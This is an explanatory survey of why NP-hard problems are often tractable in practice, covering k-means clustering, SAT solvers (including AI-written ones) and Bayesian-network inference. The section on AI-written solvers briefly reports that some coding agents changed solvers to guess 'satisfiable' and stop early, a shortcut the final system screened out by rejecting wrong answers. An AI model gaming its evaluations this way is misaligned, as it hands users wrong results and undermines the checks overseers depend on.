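The version of k-means++ that many people run has a worse guarantee than the original. The popular Python library scikit-learn draws several candidates for each new centre and keeps the one that lowers the cost most. Grunau, Özüdoğru and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Nearly Tight Analysis of Greedy k-means++* that with ℓ candidates per step, the expected ratio of the cost to the optimal cost can grow almost as fast as ℓ³(ln k)³. A worst-case comparison would therefore favour the plain version, just as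 it would favour the ellipsoid method over the simplex method.

### How good the solutions are in practice

A guarantee of 10 times the optimum would not satisfy many analysts, so the case for k-means++ rests mainly on how it performs. Arthur and Vassilvitskii compared it with Lloyd's method from uniformly random starting points on four data sets, with 20 runs for each setting. Two of the data sets were synthetic, with 10,000 points in tight, widely separated groups. The others were real, one on cloud cover and one on intrusions into computer networks. These are some of their results for 25 clusters:

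| Data set | Points | Dimensions | Random start, mean cost | k-means++, mean cost | k-means++, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 25 groups | 10,000 | 15 | 48,051 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Cloud | 1,024 | 10 | 3,626 | 2,065 | 1,989 |
| Intrusion | 494,019 | 35 | 315 million | 2.53 million | 2.06 million |

On the synthetic data, even the best of the 20 runs from random starting points ended with a k-means objective above 25,000. To succeed, a random start has to put one centre in each of the 25 groups. If the groups are equal in size, the chance of this is 25!/25²⁵, or about one in six billion. Once two distant groups share a centre and a third group has two, Lloyd's method cannot fix this. A few restarts would be enough for the rectangle but would almost never work here. k-means++ nearly always picks its next centre from a group that doesn't have one yet, because those groups contain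 almost all of the remaining squared distance.

The real data has no known grouping to compare with, and measuring the distance from the optimum requires proving what the optimum is. Exact solvers do this by branch and bound. They divide the possible clusterings into families, for example by whether two particular points share a cluster, and compute a lower bound on the k-means objective for each family. If a known clustering has a lower value than that bound, the solver discards the whole family. In the worst case this takes exponential time, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

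Arthur and Vassilvitskii report no proven minimum for the real data sets, but the optimum can be no worse than their best run, so an average run is at least as far from the optimum as it is from the best run. On the cloud data, the total squared distance for an average k-means++ run was at least 4% above the optimum for 25 or 50 clusters and at least 9% above it for 10. On the intrusion data, it was at least 17% to 29% above, depending on the number of clusters. A single run can therefore fall well short, so it makes sense to run the method many times and keep the best result. The comparison gives no upper limit on how far that best result is from the optimum.

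### Is clustering hard only when it doesn't matter?

k-means++ does so well on the synthetic data because the groups are obvious. Perhaps that is the general explanation, and clustering is hard only when it doesn't matter. Daniely, Linial and Saks (2012), in *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter*, argue for this view. They define what it means for a clustering to be good and show that, in many cases, a good one can be found efficiently if it exists. They conclude that people should not regard clustering as a hard task.

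To make the claim precise, we need a condition for data to count as "clusterable" and a proof that some fast method succeeds whenever the condition holds. Ben-David reviewed the main proposals in 2015, and two of them have been especially influential.

Ostrovsky, Rabani, Schulman and Swamy call data ε-separated if the squared error of the best solution with k clusters is less than ε² times that of the best solution with k − 1. When ε is small, removing one cluster greatly increases the error. They prove that on such data, a variant of Lloyd's method with a seeding rule much like that of k-means++ finds a near-optimal solution with high probability. The rectangle has a squared error of 1 with two clusters and 101 with one, so ε² is about 1/100.

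Balcan, Blum and Gupta assume that there is a correct grouping, which clustering is meant to recover, and that every clustering whose cost is within a factor c of the minimum agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of the points. Under this assumption, they can find a clustering close to the correct one in polynomial time, even when c is so small that getting within a factor c of the minimum cost is NP-hard in general. The 10-by-1 rectangle easily satisfies the condition, because its second-best clustering costs 67 times as much as the best. The nearly square rectangle described earlier, with sides 1 and 1.01, fails it.

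Ben-David sympathises with the thesis but thinks these results do little to support it. He argues that a useful condition should hold for most of the data people want to cluster and should guarantee that an efficient method succeeds. Ideally, there would also be a quick way to test whether a data set meets the condition, and the guarantee would cover a method people already use. He works out how large the constants in the proofs are and finds that the theorems apply only to data whose clusters are extremely well separated.

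For Ostrovsky and colleagues' condition, ε² has to be at most about 1/200 before the guarantee has any real content. For two clusters they promise a cost of at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the optimum, where ρ = 100ε²/(1 − ε²). The 10-by-1 rectangle gives ρ = 1 exactly, so the theorem promises nothing at all about it. The rectangle would have to be about 14 units wide to reach 1/200, with each centre 28 times as far from the other as from its own points. (Ben-David gives a ratio of at least 200, which fits squared distances better than distances.)

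The result of Balcan and colleagues has a similar problem. Ben-David calculates that it is non-trivial only if, for nearly every point, the next-nearest centre is farther away than the point's own centre by at least 20 times the average distance between a point and its centre.

A third, seemingly more modest condition, centre stability, requires every point to be at least α times closer to its own centre than to any other. Fast exact methods exist for α above 1 + √2, or about 2.4, at least for k-median, a relative of k-means that adds up plain distances. For round clusters of equal size, this means centres about 3.4 radii apart. Because the radius is the distance to the farthest point, a single stray point between two groups can violate the condition. There is also little room to lower the threshold, since finding the best k-median clustering is NP-hard for general distances when α is below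 2. Above about 3.7, the problem is almost trivial because every point is closer to all members of its own cluster than to any outsider.

Ben-David doesn't test whether real data sets meet these conditions. They all refer to the best clustering, which is NP-hard to find, and he suspects that testing them is NP-hard too. Arthur and Vassilvitskii's results on their cloud data allow a rough check of Ostrovsky and colleagues' condition. The lowest squared error they found with 10 clusters was 5,632, so the best solution with 24 clusters has at most that error. To meet the condition at k = 25, the best solution with 25 clusters would need at most 1/200 of the error of the best solution with 24, and so at most about 28. k-means++ averaged 2,065 with 25 clusters, and Reddy's theorem limits its expected error to 12.5 times the optimum, so the optimum is roughly 165 or more. The cloud data therefore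 don't meet the condition at 25 clusters, and by the same calculation the intrusion data don't meet it at 25 or 50.

This evidence comes from only two data sets, but it supports Ben-David's judgement that the conditions are too strict. It doesn't refute the thesis, because the conditions are only sufficient for success, and Ben-David says his figures reflect what theorists can currently prove. Better proofs might require less separation, although he doubts they will require much less, and he would prefer conditions that don't simply require the clusters to be far apart. Under the milder separation that Anand and colleagues consider, their guarantee is still a factor of just over 2, which is much weaker than a guarantee of finding the right groups.

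The thesis is also weak where people use k-means without expecting any groups, and no theorem about separated data can fix that. An engineer who compresses a signal replaces each measurement with the nearest of k standard values, and she wants the total error to be small whether or not the measurements form clusters. A solution 20% above the minimum is a real loss to her, so the difficulty of finding a better one matters. Other clustering tasks don't fit the formal problem. Ben-David mentions a hospital that merges duplicate patient records, where nobody knows the number of clusters in advance or cares about the sum of squares. He suggests that clustering may seem easy partly because of uses like this.

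### When Lloyd's method fails on easy data

The thesis is not true of Lloyd's method, which can fail even when the data contain groups that some fast method can find. Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*. They describe data with two recoverable groups on which Lloyd's method returns almost any starting division of the points unchanged.

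In their model, the two true centres are random points in d dimensions, with variance 1 in each coordinate. Every data point is one of these centres plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. They look at the case where σ² is larger than the number of points n. Any single coordinate gives almost no information about which group a point belongs to, but with enough coordinates the small differences add up.

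Lloyd's method fails here because each point pulls the mean of its own cluster towards itself. Suppose there are 40 points, 20 from each group, with σ² = 40, and the current clustering is right except for one misplaced point. That point sits in a cluster of 21, and its average squared distance per coordinate from that cluster's mean is 2 × (20/21)² + 40 × (1 − 1/21), or about 39.9. The first term arises because the point is in the wrong group, and the 1/21 because the mean includes the point. Its average squared distance per coordinate from the mean of the correct cluster, which doesn't include it, is 40 × (1 + 1/19), or about 42.1. The wrong centre is nearer, so the next round leaves the point where it is. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens whenever σ² is above about 18.

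Chance differences between points would often override this effect if there were few coordinates, but with very many they average out and nearly every point stays in its cluster. Lederman and colleagues prove that when d exceeds some multiple of n³, then with high probability every division of the points into two clusters, except very unbalanced ones, is stable under Lloyd's method. The method then returns the clustering it was given. If the analyst starts from centres instead, the clusters don't change after points are first assigned to them.

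Hartigan's 1975 method corrects the error with a small change. It takes one point at a time and computes how much the sum of squared distances would change if the point moved to another cluster, including the effect on both means. Removing a point from a cluster of m points lowers the sum by m/(m − 1) times the point's squared distance from the cluster's mean, and adding it to a cluster of m points raises the sum by m/(m + 1) times its squared distance from that cluster's mean. The point moves if the decrease is larger than the increase.

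Moving the misplaced point lowers the k-means objective by 21/20 × 39.9, or 41.9, in its current cluster and raises it by 19/20 × 42.1, or 40.0, in the correct one, so the point moves. The two weights exactly cancel the point's influence on its own cluster's mean, so the noise contributes 40 to both amounts and only the real difference between the groups remains.

The same correction also works for the 10-by-1 rectangle. Starting from the top/bottom split, removing the top-left corner from its pair lowers the cost by 2 × 25 = 50, and adding it to the bottom pair raises it by 2/3 × 26, or about 17. The method therefore moves the corner, and the cost falls from 100 to about 67. It then moves the bottom-right corner to join the top-right one, and the cost falls to 1. In general, Hartigan's method stops only at clusterings where Lloyd's method would also stop, and it can often improve clusterings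 where Lloyd's method stops.

For the two-group model, Lederman and colleagues prove that when d exceeds some multiple of nσ⁴, then with high probability no wrong clustering is stable under Hartigan's method. The method therefore ends at the correct clustering from essentially any start. The clustering that minimizes the k-means objective is always stable, since no move can improve it, so it must also be the correct one.

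With σ² = 40, the two true centres are only about a fifth as far apart as a typical point is from its own centre. Such data violate every condition that Ben-David reviewed for fast exact clustering by a wide margin, but a simple method still finds the best solution. Wide gaps between the clusters are therefore not necessary. High dimension alone is not enough, however, because there are some mixtures on which no known fast method succeeds.

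The theorems apply only when the number of dimensions is impractically large. For 40 points, n³ is already 64,000. Lederman and colleagues say their bounds are conservative, and they ran simulations in lower dimensions. They used 2, 5 and 10 groups of 20 points each, with 100 new data sets for every combination of noise and dimension. Lloyd's method did worst when noise and dimension were both high, even with k-means++ seeding. Hartigan's method, starting from random equal divisions, did about as well as spectral clustering, which takes more computation and was among the best techniques in the comparison. Lloyd's method did much better after principal component analysis had reduced the number of dimensions.

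They then tested the methods on four real data sets with known groups, one of photographs of 40 people's faces and three of messages from internet newsgroups. They ran each method from 500 random starts and kept its lowest-cost clustering. They measured agreement with the true groups on a scale from 0, for none, to 1, for a perfect match.

| Data set | Points | Dimensions | Clusters | Lloyd's cost above Hartigan's | Agreement, Lloyd | Agreement, Hartigan |
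|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 400 | 4,096 | 40 | 5.2% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Newsgroups A | 200 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.13% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroups B | 500 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.48% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Newsgroups C | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.57% | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Lloyd's method did well on the newsgroups by the k-means objective. After 500 starts, its objective value was within 0.6% of that of Hartigan's method on all three sets. Yet on the smallest set, where the two differed by only 0.13%, Lloyd's clustering agreed with the true groups half as well. In noisy data with thousands of dimensions, most of the objective value comes from noise that no clustering can remove, so finding the right groups changes it very little. Even Hartigan's method reached an agreement of only 0.54 on the easiest newsgroup set. On the faces, spectral clustering matched the true groups better than Hartigan's method did (0.83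 against 0.77), although its objective value was about 10% higher.

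## Boolean satisfiability and its solvers

An analyst can often accept a clustering whose objective value is a few per cent above the minimum. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) requires an assignment that satisfies every clause, so an engineer who uses a logical formula to look for a fault in a circuit learns nothing from an assignment that satisfies all but one. Yet Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that modern SAT solvers, the programs that determine whether such formulas can be satisfied, can handle millions of variables and clauses.

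### Why SAT came first

To satisfy a SAT formula, an assignment must make at least one literal (a variable or its negation) true in every clause. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals.

When Cook proved SAT NP-complete, he had no earlier NP-complete problem to reduce from, but SAT formulas are flexible enough to encode a computation directly. A variable can stand for "memory cell 7 holds a 1 after step 12". Some clauses fix the input, others require each cell to hold exactly one symbol at a time, and others require each step to follow from the one before. Each rule involves only a few neighbouring cells, so the clauses are short and their number is polynomial. The cells that hold the certificate are left free, and a final clause requires the computation to end in "yes". A satisfying assignment therefore describes a certificate and a complete record of the computer accepting it.

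Engineers use SAT solvers to check that a redesigned circuit still does what the old one did. They write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the two circuits give different outputs. A satisfying assignment gives them such an input, and if there is none, the circuits are equivalent. They also use SAT solvers to look for bugs in software and to work out which versions of software packages can be installed together.

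### How clause learning works

Almost all leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. It grew out of a 1962 method by Davis, Logemann and Loveland, which tries values for the variables one at a time and backs up when it gets stuck. Clause learning, which dates from the 1990s, adds a way to avoid making the same mistake twice. Here is a formula with five variables and five clauses:

1. not-a or not-c or d
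2. not-c or e
3. not-a or not-d or not-e
4. not-b or c or d
5. c or not-d

The solver begins by choosing a value, say a = true. No clause forces anything yet, so it chooses b = true and then c = true. Now only d can satisfy clause 1, so d must be true, and clause 2 forces e to be true in the same way. Deducing forced values like this is called propagation, and it takes up most of a solver's running time.

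Clause 3 is now false, which is a conflict, so the solver traces the cause backwards. Clause 2 forced e to be true, so the solver replaces "not-e" in clause 3 with the rest of clause 2 and gets "not-a or not-d or not-c". Clause 1 forced d to be true, so the solver replaces "not-d" with the rest of clause 1 and gets "not-a or not-c". The solver stops here because c is now the only variable in the clause that got its value from the last choice or its consequences. It adds "not-a or not-c" to the formula as a learned clause.

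The learned clause doesn't contain b, so the solver undoes both c and b and returns to a = true. The learned clause then forces c to be false, clause 5 forces d to be false, and clause 4 forces b to be false. All five clauses hold, whatever the value of e. The older method would have kept b = true and tried c = false, leading to a second conflict because clause 4 would then require d to be true and clause 5 would require it to be false.

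Solvers also restart from time to time. They drop all their choices but keep the learned clauses, so a bad early choice doesn't trap them for long. If our solver restarted and chose a = true again, it would get c = false at once. When choosing the next variable, solvers favour those that took part in recent conflicts. They also delete learned clauses that seem unhelpful, since every extra clause slows propagation.

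The replacement step is a rule of logic called resolution, which infers "A or B" from "x or A" and "not-x or B". If the solver derives a clause with no literals, the formula has no solution, and the list of resolution steps proves it. According to the SAT Competition's *Output Format*, every solver in the competition's main track must write a proof of this kind, which a separate program checks. This gives SAT an advantage over clustering, where an analyst may have no way to tell that a result is poor.

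### What solvers achieve now

In the annual SAT Competition, solvers run on the same formulas under a time limit. The 2025 main-track winner solved 327 of 400 formulas (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The table's 2026 figures come from *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, the Karlsruhe research group behind the parallel and cloud solver.

| Year and track | Winner or best solver | Limit per formula | Formulas solved |
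|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, main | AE-Kissat-MAB | 5,000 seconds, sequential | 327 |
| 2025, parallel | MallobSat | 1,000 seconds | 337 |
| 2026, main | satsuma-iter+kissat | 5,000 seconds, sequential | 276 |
| 2026, parallel | mallob-quick | 1,000 seconds, 32 cores | 300 |
| 2026, cloud | mallob-quick | 200 seconds, 800 cores | 301 |

The two years used different formulas, so the lower numbers in 2026 don't mean that solvers got worse. In 2026, the parallel solver could use up to 32,000 core-seconds per formula, more than six times the sequential limit, and solved 24 more formulas than the main-track winner. The cloud version could use 160,000 and solved one more. Some of the extra power is wasted because the work is hard to divide among processors, but steeply growing running times would produce the same pattern.

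The SAT Competition deliberately leaves out many easy formulas, so these results don't show what share of industrial formulas solvers can handle. Under the 2025 rules, it asked each main-track team for 20 new formulas. At least ten had to take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute and the team's own solver less than an hour.

Progress from one solver to the next is usually modest. A new way of managing learned clauses, described in *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026), raised the number of 2022 competition formulas solved by Kissat, a leading solver, from 297 to 301. In *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026), a neural network that scores variables helped another solver, CaDiCaL, solve two more formulas from the 2023 set, four more from the 2024 set and six more from the 2025 set.

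### Solvers written by AI systems

The best independently measured result for AI-assisted solver design is AE-Kissat-MAB's win in the 2025 main track. Green and colleagues say that its team used large language models to optimise an existing solver. The organisers ran the test themselves, and AE-Kissat-MAB solved six more formulas than the runner-up, a version of Kissat.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a larger gain. Their system, SATLUTION, used coding agents based on Claude models to rewrite five solvers from the 2024 competition over 70 rounds. After each round, a cluster of 800 computing nodes tested the new version on the 400 formulas from 2024. The team then tried the evolved solvers on the 2025 formulas, which the agents had not seen. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, while the official 2025 winner and runner-up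 solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The team, most of whom work at Nvidia, made these measurements itself. Green and colleagues left SATLUTION out of their comparison because its code is closed.

The agents needed close supervision. In an early trial without fixed rules, 7 of 20 rounds failed and another 8 produced much slower solvers. Some of the agents' changes made a solver guess that a formula was satisfiable and stop early. The final system rejected any version that gave a wrong answer or an invalid proof.

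Green and colleagues took 189 families of formulas, each from a common source, and had a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol write a specialized solver for each, at an average cost of $37 per run. The agent saw 80% of the formulas, and the team tested its solvers on the rest with a limit of 600 seconds. They compared each solver with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on that family. The score was the running time, with an unsolved formula counted as twice the limit. The specialized solvers had better scores on 121 of the 189 families, and on average they beat the comparison solvers by a factor of 12, or 5 if the time for checking answers is included.

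Some specialists were fragile. One scored 10,000 times worse than the general solver because the test formulas included one with shuffled variables and clauses, and the agent had never seen a shuffled formula in that family. The team also used specialists inside five real systems. When checking time was included, the specialists beat the built-in tools on new tasks in only two of the systems, both of which compare circuits. In one of those two, the specialist could handle only half of the new tasks.

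Green and colleagues also say that a general solver built from more than a hundred of their prototypes won the "SAT track" in 2026. This was probably the ranking for satisfiable formulas, since their paper lists satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organisers created separate sub-tracks for 2026 for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which can't win the regular prizes. People still write top solvers without such help. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) state in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* that no autonomous AI wrote any of their code and that they did not use AI to tune it.

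Smaller projects have had mixed results. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) reports an 11% better score for the widely used solver Z3 in preliminary tests. Sun and colleagues' AutoSAT uses a language model to write a solver's heuristics. It beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 data sets but Kissat on only 4.

These results are consistent with the NP-hardness of SAT. Green and colleagues found that the agents picked suitable algorithms from the existing literature rather than inventing new ones. The agents' gains come from fitting the method to the source of the formulas, which worst-case analysis ignores.

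### Random 3-SAT

Random formulas are far harder for their size than formulas from practical problems. To make a random 3-SAT formula, we pick three different variables from n for each of m clauses and negate each variable with probability one half. In the early 1990s, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque found that the difficulty depends mainly on the ratio m/n. When the ratio is low, most formulas have many solutions and a solver soon finds one. When it is high, most formulas have none and each line of search soon runs into a conflict. Running times peak in between, near 4.27 clauses per variable, where about half of large formulas are satisfiable.

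There must be a changeover because almost no large formula has a solution once m/n is above ln 2/ln(8/7), or about 5.19. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero above that ratio as n grows. The changeover comes earlier because a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions raise the average. At a ratio of 4.27 and 300 variables, the expected number is about 10¹⁶, even though roughly half the formulas have no solution. The figure of 4.27 comes from a calculation in statistical physics. Mathematicians have proved the same kind of prediction for formulas with sufficiently long clauses, but not for clauses of three literals.

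Unsatisfiable random formulas are difficult because, as Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988, almost all of them need resolution proofs of exponential length at any fixed ratio above the threshold. A higher ratio makes the exponent smaller, but the length is still exponential. At the peak, a formula with several hundred variables can be too hard for a solver that handles an industrial formula with a million.

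### Why industrial formulas are easier

One explanation is that a few variables control the rest. In 2003 Williams, Gomes and Selman defined a backdoor as a set of variables that, once set correctly, leave a formula that a simple, fast method can solve. They found small backdoors in several structured formulas, including one of 12 variables in a planning problem with 6,783 variables. A solver given those 12 would have to try at most 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Random 3-SAT formulas seem to have much larger backdoors, containing a substantial fraction of the variables.

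But the solver isn't given these variables in advance. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to pick 12 variables out of 6,783, so a small backdoor helps only if the solver has a way to find it. The heuristic of choosing variables from recent conflicts may do this, but the existence of a backdoor doesn't prove that it does.

Another explanation is community structure. If we link variables that appear in the same clause, the resulting network for an industrial formula tends to split into groups with many links inside them and few between them, as one might expect of a circuit made from separate modules. Ansótegui, Giráldez-Cru and Levy found in 2012 that this grouping is much stronger in industrial formulas than in random ones, and Newsham and colleagues found in 2014 that measures of it correlate with running time. A plausible mechanism is that the solver can work on one group for a while and learn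 clauses that concern only that group.

Strong grouping isn't enough to make a formula easy, though. Combining 100 copies of a hard random formula, each with its own variables, produces a network of 100 groups with no links between them. Its modularity (the standard measure of grouping, with a maximum of 1) is at least 0.99, yet deciding the combined formula is at least as hard as deciding the original.

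The third explanation is that unsatisfiable industrial formulas have short resolution proofs. The evidence is direct, because solvers in the main track write out their proofs. Codel and colleagues say that checking a proof takes about as long as finding it. But the explanation comes close to restating the success it is supposed to explain, because any clause-learning solver that finishes quickly on an unsatisfiable formula has produced a short proof. It also doesn't explain how the solver finds that proof. In 2019 Atserias and Müller proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a resolution proof whose length is within a polynomial of the shortest. Nor does the explanation cover satisfiable formulas, which have no proof of unsatisfiability.

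Zulkoski and colleagues compared several of these measures in 2018 on nearly 7,000 industrial and specially constructed formulas. Individual measures such as backdoor size and community structure correlated only weakly with solving time, but certain combinations predicted it much better. Each measure therefore seems to capture part of what makes a formula easy, but researchers have not yet found a property that industrial formulas have, that a solver can exploit, and that guarantees a fast answer. Conditions for easy clustering have a similar problem, since the proofs cover only data with much wider gaps between clusters than k-means seems to need.

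Part of the difficulty may depend on the solver as well as the formula. Green and colleagues took three sets of problems that involve counting, such as "exactly two of these must be true", and translated them into clauses in up to seven ways. On one set, the general solvers performed worst on the simplest translation, while the specialised solvers performed best on it. The specialised solvers could detect the counting in that version and reason about it directly.

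### Where clause learning must fail

Pigeonhole formulas show how much can depend on the method of reasoning. They encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole, which is obviously false. The variable x(i,j) means that pigeon i is in hole j. For each pigeon, a clause puts it in at least one hole, and for each hole and each pair of pigeons, a clause keeps at least one of them out. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards.

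In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle has a length that grows exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution has no compact way to express the fact that there are more pigeons than holes. Clause-learning solvers produce resolution proofs, so they take exponential time on pigeonhole formulas however they choose variables, schedule restarts or delete clauses.

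Cook had already shown in 1976 that one extra rule is enough to make the pigeonhole proofs short. The rule lets the solver introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. Suppose 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes, one to a hole. If the last pigeon and the last hole are removed, any other pigeon that was in that hole can move to the one the last pigeon left, so 10 pigeons fit into 9 holes. The new variables describe this smaller arrangement, and the proof repeats the step until two pigeons fit into one hole, which is impossible. The total length of the proof is polynomial in the number of pigeons.

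Arithmetic also shows that 11 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only 10 holes. If we treat true as 1 and false as 0, each pigeon's variables add up to at least 1, so the sum of all the variables is at least 11. Each hole's variables add up to at most 1, so the same sum is at most 10, which is a contradiction. VeriPB, one of the competition's proof formats, accepts this kind of reasoning. One specialist solver that Green and colleagues tested uses the same idea on formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard. It detects the puzzle and proves that the constraints require more rooks than the rows can hold.

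The same thing happens with parity constraints, which require an odd or even number of certain variables to be true. Green and colleagues point out that clause learning can need exponentially long proofs for these, while Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for systems of linear equations, solves them in polynomial time. Elimination can't handle other kinds of clause, so a general solver has to combine methods. Schreiber and colleagues' parallel solver runs Gaussian elimination and a program called Satsuma alongside clause learning. Satsuma looks for symmetries, such as two pigeons that can be swapped without changing the problem, and adds clauses that rule out equivalent arrangements. The 2026 main-track winner also pairs Satsuma with an ordinary clause-learning solver.

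The difficulty in these cases came from the method, and a different rule of reasoning removed it. Probably no rule does this for every formula. If some proof system had a short, quickly checkable proof for every unsatisfiable formula, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates. Most theorists doubt that the two are equal. A richer set of rules also gives the solver more possible next steps, so a short proof may exist and still be hard to find. For random 3-SAT formulas just above the threshold, no known rule gives short proofs.

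## Probabilistic inference in Bayesian networks

A SAT solver has to find only one assignment that satisfies its formula, but a doctor who wants to know how probable a disease is has to weigh every combination of conditions that could have produced the patient's symptoms. Bayesian networks are a common way to state problems like the doctor's, and van der Gaag and Renooij (2025) mention medical diagnosis and information retrieval among the networks' uses. Computing a probability in such a network is NP-hard, and so is estimating one when there is evidence to take into account.

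### Networks and evidence

A Bayesian network has one variable for each uncertain fact, with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The arrows never form a cycle. The variables with arrows into X are its parents, and a table gives the probability of each value of X for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of a complete assignment:

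Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Suppose a car's battery is flat on 2% of mornings and its tank is empty on 5%, independently. Either fault stops the car from starting, and with neither fault the car still fails to start 1% of the time. The network has arrows from "battery" and "tank" to "starts". The car fails to start with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 7.8%, so after a failure the probability of a flat battery is 0.02/0.078, or about 26%. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, the probability of a flat battery falls back to 2%, because the empty tank already accounts for the failure.

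Inference means computing Pr(h | e), the probability of a possibility h given the evidence e, which consists of the observed values of some variables. The direct method adds up the probabilities of all complete assignments that agree with e, and the number of these assignments doubles with every extra yes-or-no variable.

### From satisfiability to counting

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that inference is NP-hard by turning SAT formulas into networks. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* works through a similar reduction for the formula "not-(x₁ or x₂) and not-x₃". Each variable of the formula becomes a network variable without parents that is true with probability ½. Each connective becomes a variable whose table copies the connective's truth table, so the one for "x₁ or x₂" is true with probability 1 if either parent is true and with probability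 0 otherwise. The variable for the outermost connective is true exactly when the formula is, so its probability of being true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables in the formula. The example formula is true only when all three variables are false, so the probability is 1/8. For any formula, the probability is above zero exactly when a solution exists.

The exact probability also gives the number of solutions, which is usually harder to find than a single solution. Counting solutions is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P complete"). Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that anyone who could solve such a problem quickly could do the same for everything in NP and coNP, and much more.

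In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Roth (1993) proved that counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. A formula without negations always has a solution, because setting every variable to true satisfies it. Roth showed that counting the solutions of such formulas is still intractable, even if the clauses are very short. For most of the restricted classes he studied, he showed that estimating the count is also intractable.

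The vertex cover problem shows why even a rough count of a formula's solutions can be hard to get. Take a graph and replace each point with t variables. For every link between points u and v, add the clause "uᵢ or vⱼ" for each pair of their variables. These clauses all hold only if every variable of u is true or every variable of v is. In any solution, the points whose variables are all true form a vertex cover, and each point outside the cover has 2ᵗ − 1 possible settings. If t is large, the smallest covers account for almost all the solutions. With 20 points and t = 60, a graph whose smallest cover has 9 points has at least a trillion times as many solutions as one whose smallest cover has 10. Even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 500,000 would be enough to determine the size of the smallest cover, which is NP-hard to find.

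### Two kinds of error

Whether an estimate is hard to get depends on how we measure its error. An absolute error of ε means that the estimate lies within ε of the true probability. A relative error of ε means that it lies within a factor of 1 + ε. For a true probability of one in a million, an estimate of 0.001 has a tiny absolute error but is a thousand times too high. Kwisthout's survey of the known results covers both kinds:

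| | Absolute error ε | Relative error ε |
|---|---|---|
| **No evidence** | Fast by sampling for any fixed ε | NP-hard for every ε |
| **With evidence** | NP-hard for every ε below ½ | NP-hard for every ε |

Without evidence, a program can estimate the probability of h by repeatedly drawing a value for each variable, parents first, and recording how often h occurs. By a standard bound, about 18,500 samples put the estimate within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence, however large the network is. Cooper's reduction doesn't rule this out, because an estimate of 0.000 doesn't show whether a formula has no solutions or a few. The reduction does rule out any guarantee on relative error, because an estimate within any given factor of the true probability would be zero exactly when the formula has no solutions, and so would show whether it has one. Roth's result on estimating counts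 also concerns relative error.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the results for networks with evidence in 1993. Their proof for absolute error uses networks with only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error than always answering 0.5, which is off by at most ½.

A small addition to Cooper's network shows how evidence makes absolute error hard to control. Let A be true with probability ½ and B with probability 2⁻²ⁿ, where n is the number of variables in the formula. The observed variable E is true if A is true and the formula holds, or if A is false and B is true. Suppose we observe that E is true. If the formula has no solution, A must be false, so Pr(A | E) = 0. If it has at least one, Pr(A | E) is at least 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ), which is about 0.999999 for 20 variables. Any estimate of Pr(A | E) with an absolute error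 clearly below ½ would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

The evidence in this network is extremely improbable. Rejection sampling, the simplest way to use evidence, draws samples as before and throws away those that disagree with the evidence. If the 20-variable formula has no solution, E is true about once in two trillion samples. Rejection sampling is fast when the evidence is fairly probable, so a case can be hard only if the network makes the evidence very unlikely. Medical evidence is often very unlikely, since a patient with ten recorded symptoms has a combination that few others share.

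### Variable elimination and treewidth

Exact inference is easy in many large networks. Suppose 100 yes-or-no variables form a chain, X₁ → X₂ → … → X₁₀₀. The full table of joint probabilities has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. To find Pr(X₁₀₀), we can compute the two probabilities for X₂ by summing over X₁, then the two for X₃ by summing over X₂, and so on. This takes 99 steps, each with two sums of two terms.

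Variable elimination applies this idea to any network. It removes one variable at a time by multiplying together the tables that mention the variable and summing over its values, which leaves a new table over its neighbours. The running time depends on how large these tables become, which depends on the order of removal. If one disease causes 30 symptoms, removing the disease first creates a table over all 30, with about a billion entries. Removing the unobserved symptoms first keeps every table to at most two variables. Finding the best order is NP-hard, according to *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, but simple rules, such as removing the variable with the fewest neighbours, often find a good one.

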